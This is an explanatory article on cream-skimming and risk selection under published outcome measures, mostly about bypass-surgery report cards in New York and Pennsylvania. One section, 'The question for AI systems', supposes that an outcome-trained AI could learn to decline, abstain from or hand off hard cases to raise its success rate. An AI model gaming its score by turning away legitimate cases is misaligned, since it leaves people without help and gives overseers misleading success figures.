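# Risk selection and cream-skimming under outcome-based performance measurement

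## What is risk selection, and how are outcomes measured and adjusted?

Risk selection means accepting or declining cases according to how they are likely to affect one's own score or income. It is also called cream-skimming, creaming or cherry-picking. It can arise wherever a provider, such as a surgeon, hospital, job-training firm or school, is judged by the outcomes of the people it serves and has some say in who those people are. The best-studied example is heart surgery. In the early 1990s, the American states of New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary artery bypass grafting (bypass surgery), an open-heart operation that routes blood around blocked arteries.

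Suppose a cardiologist refers an elderly patient with failing kidneys, a weak heart and a recent heart attack to a surgeon in one of those states. The surgeon estimates that the patient has about a one in five chance of dying after the operation, but thinks the outlook without it is worse. If the surgeon operates and the patient dies, the state counts the death in the figure it publishes under the surgeon's name, but if the surgeon declines, the case isn't counted, whatever happens to the patient.

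Declining to operate may still be the right medical decision, since some patients are too ill to benefit from surgery. It is risk selection if the surgeon would have operated had the outcomes not been published. A fall in the number of very sick patients having surgery is therefore not proof of harm. In *Is More Information Better?*, the best-known economic study of the two states, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) acknowledge that such a shift could even do good if surgeons had previously been operating on too many of the sickest patients.

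### Scores, and why they rise

An outcome measure is a score computed from what happened to the people or tasks a provider handled, such as a death rate or the share of jobseekers who found work. A report card is a public table of such scores for named providers. In heart surgery, the usual measure is operative mortality. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), defines it as death during the hospital stay or within 30 days of the operation.

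The time window for counting deaths can change whether care appears to have improved. Iezzoni's textbook chapter *Getting Started and Defining Terms* describes a voluntary programme in Cleveland that gathered hospital death rates from 1991 to 1997. Over those years, risk-adjusted deaths in hospital fell by up to 4.8 percent, but deaths within 30 days of admission did not change significantly because patients were dying soon after discharge instead, when the measure no longer counted them. New York's surgeon reports for 2014 to 2016 close most of that gap by counting deaths from any cause within 30 days or before discharge, whichever period is longer (*Association Between Cardiac Surgeons' Number of Years in Practice and Surgical Outcomes*).

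A raw death rate also reflects both the quality of a provider's work and its case mix, meaning how easy or hard its cases are. In May 1991, the Los Angeles Times article *Are Patients Entitled to Know Doctor's Record of Competence?* reported that an unnamed New York surgeon, "Dr. X", had lost 17 of every 100 bypass patients in the previous year, while some colleagues lost fewer than 5. The state had reportedly adjusted the figures for how sick the patients were. Even so, a reader could not tell whether Dr. X was incompetent, inexperienced, or working in a badly run hospital, and many experts thought the usual adjustments were too weak to be fair to doctors who took the sickest patients.

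A score may improve because the provider does better work, for example with a more practised team or closer care after the operation. It may also improve because patients are better matched to providers. Dranove and colleagues point out that a good surgeon's advantage is probably larger with sick patients than with healthy ones, so sending the sick to the best surgeons can improve outcomes overall. Suppose a very sick patient has an 8% risk of death with the stronger of two surgeons and 14% with the weaker, while a healthy patient has a 1% risk with the stronger and 1.5% with the weaker. If the sick patient goes to the stronger surgeon and the healthy one to the weaker, the two risks add up to 9.5 percentage points. If the patients are swapped, the total is 15.

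A weaker surgeon's record improves when a sick patient goes to a stronger surgeon instead. It improves just as much if the weaker surgeon turns the patient away and nobody else operates, because in both cases the patient drops off the weaker surgeon's list. Researchers can distinguish matching from selection only by following the patients, including those who never have surgery. For this reason, Dranove and colleagues studied all elderly Americans admitted to hospital with a heart attack as well as those who had bypass surgery. They concluded that both matching and selection had occurred in New York and Pennsylvania.

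### Declining, parking and dumping

A provider can avoid a hard case without refusing it. For example, the Work Programme, a British scheme that ran from 2011 to 2017, paid private firms mainly when long-term unemployed people found jobs and kept them. The government allocated claimants to the main contractors at random, so those firms could not choose their clients, but they could still choose which ones to help. Carter and Whitworth (2015), in *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*, use "parking" for the deliberate withholding of time, energy or money from clients who face large barriers to work. They quote one provider who described a traffic-light system in which staff saw a "green" client once or twice a week and expected activity from an "amber" one at least once a fortnight, while a "red" client might get a phone call once a month. The provider said that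 parking was happening, although colleagues avoided the word because it was "politically incorrect".

Health economists call this "skimping", meaning giving severely ill patients less service than they need. The meaning of "creaming" also varies. *Effective contracting of employment and health services* (Doyle, Nightingale and colleagues, 2024), a review for the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, applies the term to providers who focus on clients with good job prospects and neglect those with complex needs. That includes favouring some existing clients over others as well as selecting clients at intake.

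Dumping means getting rid of a case by passing it to someone else. Hospitals often do this for financial reasons, to avoid patients whose treatment will cost more than it brings in. The U.S. Congress passed the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act against dumping in emergency care. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights writes in *Patient Dumping* (2014) that the law targets hospitals that fail to screen, treat or appropriately transfer patients.

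Whether a provider has reason to cream-skim, park or dump depends on how it is scored. A death rate counts every patient a surgeon accepts, so neglecting an accepted patient makes the score worse, and the surgeon's incentive is to be selective about whom to accept. A fee for each job found counts only successes. A firm that neglects a client it doesn't expect to place loses only a fee it did not expect to earn, so it has reason to park that client. Dumping a patient on another hospital improves a death rate if the death counts against whichever hospital has the patient last.

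### How risk adjustment works

The standard remedy is risk adjustment, which corrects an outcome measure for recorded differences in case mix. Iezzoni defines it as accounting for patient-related factors before examining the outcomes of care, and insists that the term means little unless the outcome, period, population and purpose are specified. Her example is two men with the same kind of lung cancer. One has a small tumour and a low risk of dying soon, but his extensive tests and major surgery make his costs high. The other is dying at home under hospice care, and his costs are low. A model built to predict costs would rank the two men in the wrong order if used to predict deaths.

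For bypass surgery, New York's method starts with the hospital's record of each patient. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, describe a list of roughly 40 clinical conditions, among them diabetes, kidney failure and an earlier heart attack. Analysts then fit a logistic regression, a statistical model that converts a list of characteristics into a probability between 0 and 1:

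*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …))

Here *p* is the patient's predicted risk of death. Each *x* records a characteristic; for instance, it is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not. The analysts estimate the constant *a* and the weights *b* from the outcomes of patients across the state, so a condition that was strongly associated with death gets a large positive weight.

Adding up the predicted risks of all of a surgeon's patients gives the number of deaths expected if those patients had received care of average quality for the state. Dividing the actual deaths by the expected deaths gives the observed-to-expected ratio, which is above 1 when more patients died than the model predicted. The analysts multiply this ratio by the statewide death rate to express it as a death rate. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care*, which used surgeon report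 cards from five states, sets out the same formula with rates in place of counts, which gives the same result because the number of patients cancels out.

Suppose two surgeons each operate on 200 patients in a state where 3% of bypass patients die. The figures are invented.

| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a predicted risk of 1% | 150 | 200 |
| Patients with a predicted risk of 9% | 50 | 0 |
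| Expected deaths | 1.5 + 4.5 = 6 | 2 |
| Actual deaths | 6 | 3 |
| Raw death rate | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 6 ÷ 6 = 1.0 | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 1.0 × 3% = 3.0% | 1.5 × 3% = 4.5% |

Surgeon A looks twice as dangerous as Surgeon B on the raw figures. After adjustment, A is exactly average and B is worse than average, because B lost three patients from a group in which the model predicted two deaths. If the model is right about the risks, treating the 50 sick patients doesn't hurt A's adjusted result on average, since each one raises the predicted deaths by as much as the deaths likely to occur.

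B's figure is sensitive to a single death, though. It would have been 3.0% with one death fewer and 6.0% with one more. The model also cannot adjust for anything the hospital did not record. Dranove and colleagues give the example of two patients whose data may correctly show that both have diabetes, although one has a much more severe or complicated form. A surgeon who examines both can see the difference. Unrecorded risk, meaning difficulty that the provider can see but the model omits, makes selection possible even after adjustment.

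### How New York began publishing

In 1988, New York's health commissioner received figures showing very large differences between hospitals in deaths after heart surgery, but nobody knew how much of the variation arose because some hospitals treated sicker patients. The state set up its Cardiac Surgery Reporting System in 1989 with guidance from a committee of independent heart specialists, as the New York State Department of Health's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative* page records. Leivaditis and colleagues date public reporting to 1989, but the public first saw hospital figures in December 1990.

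Surgeons' names became public later, after the newspaper Newsday sued for the surgeon-level data (Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono, 1996, *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics*). The department resisted, arguing that most surgeons did too few operations in a year for a stable death rate (Surgeon B's problem in the table). The department lost, and Newsday printed the figures in December 1991. Doctors were so angry that the advisory committee voted to recommend that hospitals stop sending data that identified individual physicians. Under a compromise in 1992, the state agreed to pool three years of operations and to name only surgeons who had done at least 200 in a single hospital over that time. It has published surgeons' figures since that year.

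### The question for AI systems

Developers can train an AI system by reward, which is called reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task many times, and a grader gives each attempt a numerical score. The grader may be a person, a program that checks the answer or a record of how the case turned out. Training then adjusts the system's internal numerical settings so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, the system comes to behave in whatever way scored well, even if nobody wrote that behaviour down as a rule or thought of it beforehand.

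An outcome-trained AI is a system whose rewards depend on how its cases turned out, for instance whether a customer's problem stayed solved or whether software passed its tests. It may have a decline option, which is any action that keeps a case off its record, such as refusing, abstaining, handing the case to a person or calling the request out of scope. Its coverage is the share of offered cases that it accepts.

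A system trained in this way might learn to take only the cases likely to look successful, which would raise its success rate but reduce its coverage. This could happen without anything like a surgeon's worry about reputation. If handing over a hard case reliably scored better than trying it and failing, training would make handing over more common, just as it makes correct answers more common. A company that charges its customers for each success also has a commercial reason to steer its system towards easy cases, however the developer trained it. As with the surgeon, some declining is desirable. A system is right to pass a case to a person who will handle it better, but its success rate on the cases it keeps would be the same if that person did not exist.

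## Why can a published success rate reward turning hard cases away?

A surgeon's published death rate can fall while more patients die. In an invented example, a cardiologist refers 100 patients to one surgeon. Eighty are low-risk, and 1% of them will die with surgery and 2% without it. The other 20 are high-risk, and 15% of them will die with surgery and 35% without it. The example assumes that nobody else will operate on a patient this surgeon declines.

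| | Surgeon operates on all 100 | Surgeon declines the 20 high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths after surgery | 0.8 + 3.0 = 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Average deaths among patients turned away | 0 | 7.0 |
| Average deaths among all 100 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| Published death rate | 3.8 ÷ 100 = 3.8% | 0.8 ÷ 80 = 1.0% |

Declining the high-risk patients cuts the published rate by almost three quarters, and on average four more people die.

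In this example, the patients who lower the surgeon's success rate the most also gain the most from surgery. Surgery reduces a high-risk patient's risk of death by 20 percentage points, which saves one life for every five operations, compared with one for every hundred operations on low-risk patients. Without surgery, 8.6 of the 100 patients would die. Operating on all of them saves 4.8 lives, 4.0 of them among high-risk patients. The 4.8 is the total treatment effect, the improvement over the untreated outcome summed over all treated cases. The published rate doesn't measure this effect because its calculation doesn't use patients' risks without surgery (2% and 35%).

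Not all real patients follow this pattern, since some are so ill that surgery would help them little. But high-risk patients usually have the most to gain, according to *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* (Waterworth, Soon and colleagues, 2008), a study from a heart unit in Manchester.

As with Surgeon A earlier, accurate risk adjustment would remove the reward. *Evaluating Skilled Experts* (Fong, 2007), a theoretical paper on how to score surgeons, accepts that perfect adjustment could do this in theory, but assumes that in practice a surgeon will always have information about a patient that the scoring system lacks.

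### Three motives that survive risk adjustment

Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why a provider might select patients even when the published scores are risk-adjusted. One is that the provider may see risks that the records don't include. Suppose the model gives all 20 high-risk patients a 15% risk, but the surgeon can tell on examination that ten of them have a risk of 8% and the other ten 22%. The surgeon accepts the 80 low-risk patients and the ten healthier high-risk ones. The model predicts 2.3 deaths and an average of 1.6 occur, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.70 and the surgeon looks 30% better than average without operating any better. If the surgeon filled the ten empty places with more patients of the same kind (15% on paper, 8% in fact), the records wouldn't show that any high-risk patients had been avoided.

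This motive requires surgeons to see risks that the model misses, and the Manchester study suggests that they do. Waterworth and colleagues followed 382 patients whom doctors had referred for planned heart surgery in the year from July 2002. Of these, 49 did not have an operation, in about two thirds of cases because the surgeon thought the risk too high. The standard European risk score, EuroSCORE, separated the two groups only weakly, with a median of 5 for patients who had no operation and 4 for those who had one. Surgeons also turned down many patients with scores below 5. The researchers concluded that surgeons were relying on their own assessment of each patient. Those assessments did identify people in danger, since 14 of the 15 deaths among the 49 were in the group that surgeons had judged too high-risk. The researchers acknowledge that these deaths don't show that surgery would have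 saved anyone.

Surgeons would lose this motive to turn hard cases away if the records captured everything they could see. If a model exaggerated the danger of a recorded condition, surgeons would even have reason to seek out patients with it, because those patients would improve their adjusted scores. Hannan, Siu and Kumar tested New York's system for bias in *Assessment of Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft-Surgery Performance in New York* (1997). For 41 of 87 surgeons, the adjusted death rate for all patients was at least as low as the rate for low-risk patients alone. They concluded that the system had no systematic bias against operating on high-risk patients. This offers some reassurance about patients whose risk was on record, but the figures include only the high-risk patients whom surgeons had accepted. If surgeons had turned away those who were sicker than they looked on paper, the remaining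 patients would tend to make the adjustment look fair.

Weaker surgeons have a further motive to turn away sick patients, even if they can't predict risk better than the risk-adjustment model. If strong and weak surgeons differ most in their results with sick patients, a weak surgeon looks most like a strong one when treating healthy patients. In the earlier illustration, the stronger of two surgeons lost 1% of healthy patients and 8% of very sick ones, while the weaker lost 1.5% and 14%. Over 100 healthy patients, they differ by half a death, which is too little to distinguish from luck. Over 100 very sick patients, they differ by six deaths. Dranove and colleagues call the evidence for a wider gap among sick patients circumstantial. They cite research showing that sick patients will travel further and pay more to reach a high-quality provider, which suggests that they have more to gain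 from one. Fong's model also assumes this wider gap, so in the model avoiding risky patients improves a weak surgeon's results more than a strong surgeon's.

A weaker provider may be unable to imitate a stronger one by turning sick patients away if the report card also shows how many operations each provider did. *Why Are Health Care Report Cards So Bad (Good)?* (Chen, 2009) models a better and a worse provider who draw on identical pools of patients. The worse one can match the better one's death rate only by turning sick patients away, but its lower number of operations then reveals that it is the worse one, so neither provider selects patients.

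The result depends on patients reading both figures and understanding what they mean together, which seems a lot to ask. Chen cites a 1995 Pennsylvania survey in which fewer than 10% of cardiologists had discussed the report card with more than 10% of their bypass patients. The result also depends on the providers having identical patient pools. If a referring doctor sends sicker patients to the better provider, that provider's death rate rises, and it may have to turn some of them away to show that it is better. In Chen's model, the better provider selects more as its quality rises, but only up to a point, after which it selects less. It stops selecting when it is so good that its quality is clear even with very sick patients.

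The remaining motive is caution, because a surgeon may be unlucky even if the model is right on average. A high-risk patient adds 0.15 to the predicted deaths and either 0 or 1 to the actual deaths. The variance of that outcome, a standard measure of random spread, is about 13 times as large as for a low-risk patient. Dranove and colleagues argue that a few unlucky deaths could push a surgeon to the bottom of the rankings and ruin the surgeon's reputation, while an equally lucky year would bring a smaller gain. A surgeon who weighs the risks this way will prefer healthy patients even if the adjustment is fair. The problem is worse for surgeons who perform few operations.

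The strength of this motive depends partly on how the score is computed. In an observed-to-expected ratio, sick patients also raise the expected number of deaths, which is the denominator. One extra death adds 1.25 to the ratio of a surgeon who operates only on the 80 low-risk patients (1 ÷ 0.8), but only 0.26 to the ratio of one who operates on all 100 (1 ÷ 3.8). Over a whole record, the ratio's standard deviation, or typical random swing, is about 1.1 for the selective surgeon and 0.5 for the other. A cautious surgeon who understood this and chose a year's patients in advance would have no reason to avoid sick patients because of random swings. But surgeons decide about one patient at a time. A surgeon with a good record and a month left before the figures close is 15 times as likely to lose the next patient if that patient is high-risk. Caution stops mattering if the surgeon performs so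 many operations that luck evens out, or if a bad score hurts the surgeon no more than a good score helps.

### The conditions for selection

These motives matter only if the provider is free to decline patients. Surgeons can usually decline bypass patients because, as Dranove and colleagues note, the great majority of these operations are planned. But a heart attack, unless it kills the patient at once, generally leads to admission, almost always at the hospital where the patient first arrives. Surgeons also disagree about who is fit for an operation. Waterworth and colleagues write that one surgeon may accept a patient whom another has turned down, so a refusal alone seldom looks improper.

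The provider must also be able to predict, at least roughly, which cases will go badly. If the surgeon couldn't tell the 20 high-risk patients from the other 80 before operating, the surgeon could reduce the number of deaths only by operating on fewer people, and the death rate would stay at 3.8% on average.

Turning hard cases away improves a surgeon's published rate only if the declined cases are also left out of the count. If the state published deaths among all 100 patients referred, whether or not they had surgery, declining the high-risk ones would raise the surgeon's death rate from 3.8% to 7.8%. The surgeon would then have an incentive to operate. Changing who is counted is one of several possible fixes.

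Finally, the stakes must be large enough to matter, and they seem to be larger at the bottom of the rankings than at the top. Jha and Epstein studied New York's data from 1989 to 2002 and found that the reports, good or bad, did not change hospitals' market share, according to MDedge, a medical news service. Surgeons with low grades, however, were more likely to retire or stop practising. In *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?*, Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues found that Pennsylvania surgeons with poor ratings, or with no rating, did fewer operations after publication, but highly rated surgeons did not gain any. Neither result proves that the report cards caused the losses, since some of the surgeons with poor results may have been about to leave anyway. But a surgeon who saw this pattern would have good reason to care more about avoiding a bad score than about earning an excellent one.

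A few deaths can determine whether a surgeon's published results look good or bad. Among 614 surgeons in the public reports of five states, the median adjusted death rate after bypass surgery was 1.22%, according to *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care*. At that rate, a surgeon who does 200 operations loses two or three patients.

### Duty, income and the alternative of doing better work

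Surgeons care about more than their scores, and many would see it as their duty to operate on someone who is likely to die otherwise. Leivaditis and colleagues call this "surgical courage", a willingness to offer surgery to patients who could benefit substantially even though the operation is unusually complex or dangerous. They worry that public reporting discourages it.

Economic theory offers one account of how a score could weaken a sense of duty. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils in the tested basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write and speak well. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount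 of work without a bonus and, up to that point, don't mind how they divide it between tasks. On a fixed wage, a worker is therefore willing to divide it as the employer would like. Once the employer pays extra for the measured task, the worker moves effort towards it. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract may contain no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

A report card rewards a surgeon for keeping alive the patients who have surgery, but not for accepting the patients who need it. Selection is in one way worse than teaching to the test. Pupils whose teacher concentrates on the test at least learn what is on it, whereas a surgeon who refuses a sick patient gets a better death rate without treating anyone better. But the theory exaggerates the danger by assuming that workers don't mind how they divide their effort. A surgeon with a strong sense of duty would rather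 accept a dying patient than refuse one, and a small threat to reputation may not change that. The theory gives a reason to expect surgeons to turn away some sick patients, but it can't be used to predict how many.

Financial incentives may favor either accepting or declining high-risk patients. A surgeon who earns a fee per operation loses a fifth of the income from 100 operations by declining the 20 high-risk patients. If a bad rating would cost the surgeon a year's income from 100 operations, declining them makes financial sense only if it lowers the chance of that rating by more than 20 percentage points. But a surgeon who can fill those places with healthier patients loses no income, so selection should be more tempting to a surgeon with a waiting list than to one with empty operating slots.

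A provider can also respond to a bad score by improving its care. *Hospital report cards* (Chen and Sivey, 2021) models two hospitals that compete for patients and can raise their published scores either by making costly improvements in quality or by selecting patients. A hospital may well do both.

### When turning a patient away helps the patient

Declining a patient is harmful if the patient would have done better with this surgeon than with the alternative. In the invented example, the alternative was no surgery and a 35% risk of death. With other alternatives, patients would fare very differently, but the surgeon's published rate would be exactly the same.

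| What happens to the 20 high-risk patients | Their risk of death | First surgeon's published rate | Average deaths among all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first surgeon operates | 15% | 3.8% | 3.8 |
| Nobody operates | 35% | 1.0% | 7.8 |
| A better surgeon operates | 10% | 1.0% | 2.8 |
| Nobody operates, in a version of the example where drugs work better than surgery | 12% | 1.0% | 3.2 |

In the last two rows, the patients are better off when the surgeon declines, whatever the motive. Some of the Manchester refusals were clearly like this. Of the 49 patients who had no operation, 14% did not have symptoms or disease serious enough to justify one, 8% had arteries too poor for bypass surgery to work, and 4% were better suited to angioplasty. Another 6% had refused surgery themselves. William Van Slyke, a deputy commissioner in New York's health department, defended refusals on similar grounds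 in HealthDay's *Some Doctors Avoid Heart Procedure for Risky Patients*, saying that avoiding excessively risky procedures is a judgement physicians make every day. That is a fair defence of refusals that surgeons would have made anyway, but it doesn't cover a refusal made to protect a score, unless the patient happens to be better off as a result.

In Fong's model, the harm from turning away risky patients depends on the surgeon's skill. Patients turned away by a good surgeon lose the person best able to treat them, while those turned away by a bad surgeon may find a better one or a safer treatment. A good scoring system should therefore discourage selection by good surgeons and encourage it by bad ones. But encouraging bad surgeons to select helps patients only if they have somewhere better to go, which the model assumes. If 20% of high-risk patients would die under a mediocre surgeon and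 35% would die without surgery, they are still much better off with that surgeon.

Some evidence suggests that high-risk patients in New York did reach the better surgeons. Glance, Dick, Mukamel and colleagues (2008), in *Are high-quality surgeons less likely to operate on high-risk patients*, found that for every 10-percentage-point increase in a patient's risk of death, the surgeon's ratio of observed to expected deaths was lower by 0.034. For example, if patients with a 5% risk had surgeons with an average ratio of 1.00, patients with a 15% risk had surgeons with an average ratio of about 0.97. The pattern also held within individual hospitals, and the study found no sign that the best surgeons were avoiding high-risk patients. However, the difference is small, and surgeons can lower their ratios by avoiding patients with unrecorded risks, so some of the apparently better surgeons may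 only have been more selective. The comparison also leaves out any patient whom every surgeon turned down.

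## Did bypass surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania avoid high-risk patients?

Deaths after bypass surgery in New York fell quickly once the state began to collect and publish the figures. In 1994, Hannan and colleagues reported on all 57,187 patients who had bypass surgery, without any other heart operation, in the state's 30 bypass hospitals from 1989 to 1992. The share who died in hospital fell from 3.52% to 2.78%, and the risk-adjusted death rate fell further, from 4.17% to 2.45%. Hannan and colleagues believed that the reporting programme had played a significant role.

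The actual death rate fell by 21% and the risk-adjusted rate by 41%. Since risk adjustment divides actual deaths by predicted deaths, these figures imply that the average patient's predicted risk rose by about a third in three years. On that evidence, New York's surgeons were taking more high-risk patients than before. *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017), a review by six American surgeons, also cites an increase in high-risk patients. The number of bypass patients with a predicted risk of death of at least 7.5% rose by 73% between 1990 and 1992, from 804 to 1,391, while the number of low-risk patients rose by 11%. But the predictions relied on records supplied by hospitals, so some of the rise may reflect fuller recording of risk factors.

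Unadjusted death rates avoid that problem. *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) used records from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that covers most Americans aged 65 and over. Between 1987 and 1992, the unadjusted share of patients who died within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% in New York and by 19% nationwide. By 1992, New York had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate of any state.

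It is less clear how much of this improvement came from publishing the results. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) compared New York with Massachusetts, which had no report cards at the time. Cutler and colleagues report that it found no significant difference between the two states' falls in deaths from 1990 to 1992. Hannan's later study, *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, gives more support to public reporting. It examined Medicare deaths between 1994 and 1999, and New Jersey, the only region to start a programme in those years, stood out with a significant fall in risk-adjusted deaths.

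All these studies measured deaths only among people who had surgery, so selection could explain some of the improvement.

### What surgeons and cardiologists reported

Surgeons in both states told researchers they had become more reluctant to accept high-risk patients. In *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care*, Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed a random half of Pennsylvania's cardiologists and heart surgeons in 1995, three years after the state's first report card. Of the surgeons, 63% said they were less willing to operate on severely ill patients who needed bypass surgery, and 59% of the cardiologists said they had more difficulty finding a surgeon for such patients.

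The result is more convincing because the two groups agreed. Surgeons who disliked being graded had a motive to exaggerate the harm, whereas the cardiologists were describing other people's refusals. But the cardiologists may have shared the surgeons' dislike of the report card. Among all respondents, 79% thought inadequate risk adjustment was an important limitation of the report card, and 53% thought the same of unreliable data.

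The answers do not show how many patients missed out on an operation. "Less willing" could mean an occasional refusal or a change of policy. Some later accounts overstate the answer. Dranove and colleagues, for example, describe the 63% as surgeons who accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

In 1997, Burack and colleagues sent an anonymous questionnaire to all 150 heart surgeons in New York, and 104 replied. According to the abstract of the resulting paper, *Public reporting of surgical mortality* (1999), 62% had refused to operate on at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year, primarily because of public reporting.

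Later texts give different figures for this result. Shahian and colleagues report 67%. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a New York survey in which 66% of surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally high-risk patient with an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The 66% comes from a different question, about a hypothetical choice between two patients. The 62% in the original abstract is the safest figure for actual refusals.

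Burack and colleagues compared bypass surgery with surgery for aortic dissection, for which New York did not publish surgeons' results. Surgeons reported leaving a significantly higher percentage of high-risk bypass patients without an operation than of dissection patients. This difference is consistent with publication discouraging surgery, but the two conditions also differ medically. A tear in the first part of the aorta is usually an emergency with no good alternative to surgery, while many bypass patients can be treated with drugs or angioplasty.

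In the same survey, 70% of surgeons said that their practice had not changed. That is compatible with 62% having refused a patient if most of them did so rarely. Sixty-two percent of 104 surgeons implies at least 64 refusals in a year, or roughly one for every 20 high-risk operations that New York surgeons performed in 1992. The real number was probably higher, since Shahian and colleagues note that many surgeons had refused more than one patient, but a patient whom one surgeon refused may have found another. The surgeons who did not reply may also have been less troubled by the system. If none of them had refused anyone, the share for all New York surgeons would be 43%.

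Refusals were more common among surgeons with less than ten years in practice, those with fewer than 100 cases a year, and those who also did a lot of non-cardiac surgery. This roughly fits the earlier arguments about motives, since a surgeon with few cases has more to fear from one unlucky death. Some of these refusals may have sent patients to more experienced surgeons. Confusion about the system's statistical method may also have contributed to refusals. When Burack and colleagues asked about the method, 60% of the surgeons picked the wrong answer. A surgeon who doesn't understand that a sick patient also raises the number of expected deaths will overestimate the danger of accepting one.

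### Following every heart-attack patient

Dranove and colleagues tested whether surgeons' reluctance affected patients by following elderly people admitted to hospital with a heart attack, a group that surgeons could not select. In 1994, 16% of elderly heart-attack patients had a bypass within a year, and those who did made up about a quarter of all elderly bypass patients. If publication led surgeons to refuse the sickest heart-attack patients, those patients would be missing from the surgical statistics, but their outcomes would still be counted in the heart-attack group.

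Dranove and colleagues used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 for about 1.77 million heart-attack patients and 970,000 bypass patients across the United States. They measured how ill patients had been before treatment by the inflation-adjusted cost of their hospital care in the previous year and, as a check, by the number of days they had spent in hospital that year.

They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, a method known as difference-in-differences. For a treatment such as bypass surgery, the basic equation is:

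*C* = *A*ₛ + *B*ₜ + *gZ* + *pL* + *e*

Here *C* is 1 if the patient had a bypass within a year of admission and 0 if not. *A*ₛ accounts for lasting differences between states, *B*ₜ for nationwide changes in a given year, and *Z* for the patient's age, sex, race and rural or urban home. *L* is 1 if the patient lived in a state where report cards were already in force. The coefficient of interest, *p*, is the change in the chance of surgery under report cards after accounting for the other terms, and *e* is the variation the equation doesn't explain. Further terms let the effect differ between patients who had been in hospital during the previous year (the study's sicker group) and those who had not.

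New York's early report cards did not name surgeons, so it was not obvious when their effect should begin. Dranove and colleagues therefore ran the analysis twice, once with the effect starting in 1991 in New York and 1993 in Pennsylvania, and once with it starting in 1993 in both states.

The basic pattern is visible in simple averages. The table gives hospital spending per patient in the year before admission.

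| | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | $5,015 | $4,934 | −1.6% |
| Bypass patients, all states except New York and Pennsylvania | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart-attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart-attack patients, Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | $3,055 | $3,318 | +8.6% |
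| Heart-attack patients, all states except New York and Pennsylvania | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

By 1994, only bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania had become markedly healthier by this measure. Heart-attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, so a healthier elderly population in the two states does not explain the difference. In the full analysis, the illness severity of their bypass patients fell by 3.7% to 5.3% relative to other states, depending on the measure and the start date.

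Report cards also appeared to change where patients went, in a way that looks like better matching of sicker patients to higher-quality hospitals. The severity of bypass patients fell by 11% to 19% at hospitals without large teaching programmes but hardly changed at teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues used as a rough proxy for high quality. Heart-attack patients at teaching hospitals also became sicker on average, by about 13% on the spending measure.

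The table below gives the estimated effects of report cards on heart-attack patients over the following year, in percentage points. The ranges cover the two possible start dates.

| | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Had bypass surgery | +0.8 to +1.4 | −0.1 to +0.2 |
| Had angioplasty | −1.7 to −1.0 | −1.7 to −1.5 |
| Readmitted with heart failure | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Readmitted with another heart attack | −0.2 to −0.1 | +0.4 |
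| Died | +0.1 to +0.4 | +0.4 to +0.8 |

The extra bypass operations all went to healthier patients. Sicker patients had about as many as before, relative to the trend elsewhere, and fewer of them had angioplasty. Treatment also slowed for both groups, with fewer patients having bypass surgery, angioplasty or even preliminary imaging of their heart arteries within a day of admission.

Sicker patients then did worse. Their readmissions with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points relative to healthier patients, or 2.1 points after allowing for the slight fall among the healthier group. This is a large change, since the average for all heart-attack patients was 9.4% in 1994. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because the increase among sicker patients was statistically significant with the later start date (0.8 points) but not with the earlier one. Medicare's hospital spending rose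 by around 4% per patient, and Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had left patients and society worse off, at least in the short run.

### How surgical deaths could fall at the same time

Dranove and colleagues also applied their method to bypass patients alone, as earlier researchers had done. In this analysis the report cards looked beneficial, because mortality within a year of surgery fell by 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points relative to other states. In the same Medicare records, then, outcomes improved among people who had surgery but worsened among the sicker people who might have needed it.

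An invented example shows how avoiding sicker patients can lower surgeons' death rates. Suppose that surgeons operate on 130 heart-attack patients. Of these, 100 are healthier patients, 6% of whom die within a year, and 30 are sicker patients, 20% of whom die. That makes 12 deaths, or 9.2%. After the state starts publishing results, the surgeons replace ten of the sicker patients with ten healthier ones. Deaths fall to 10.6 on average, or 8.2%, even though the surgeons have not improved.

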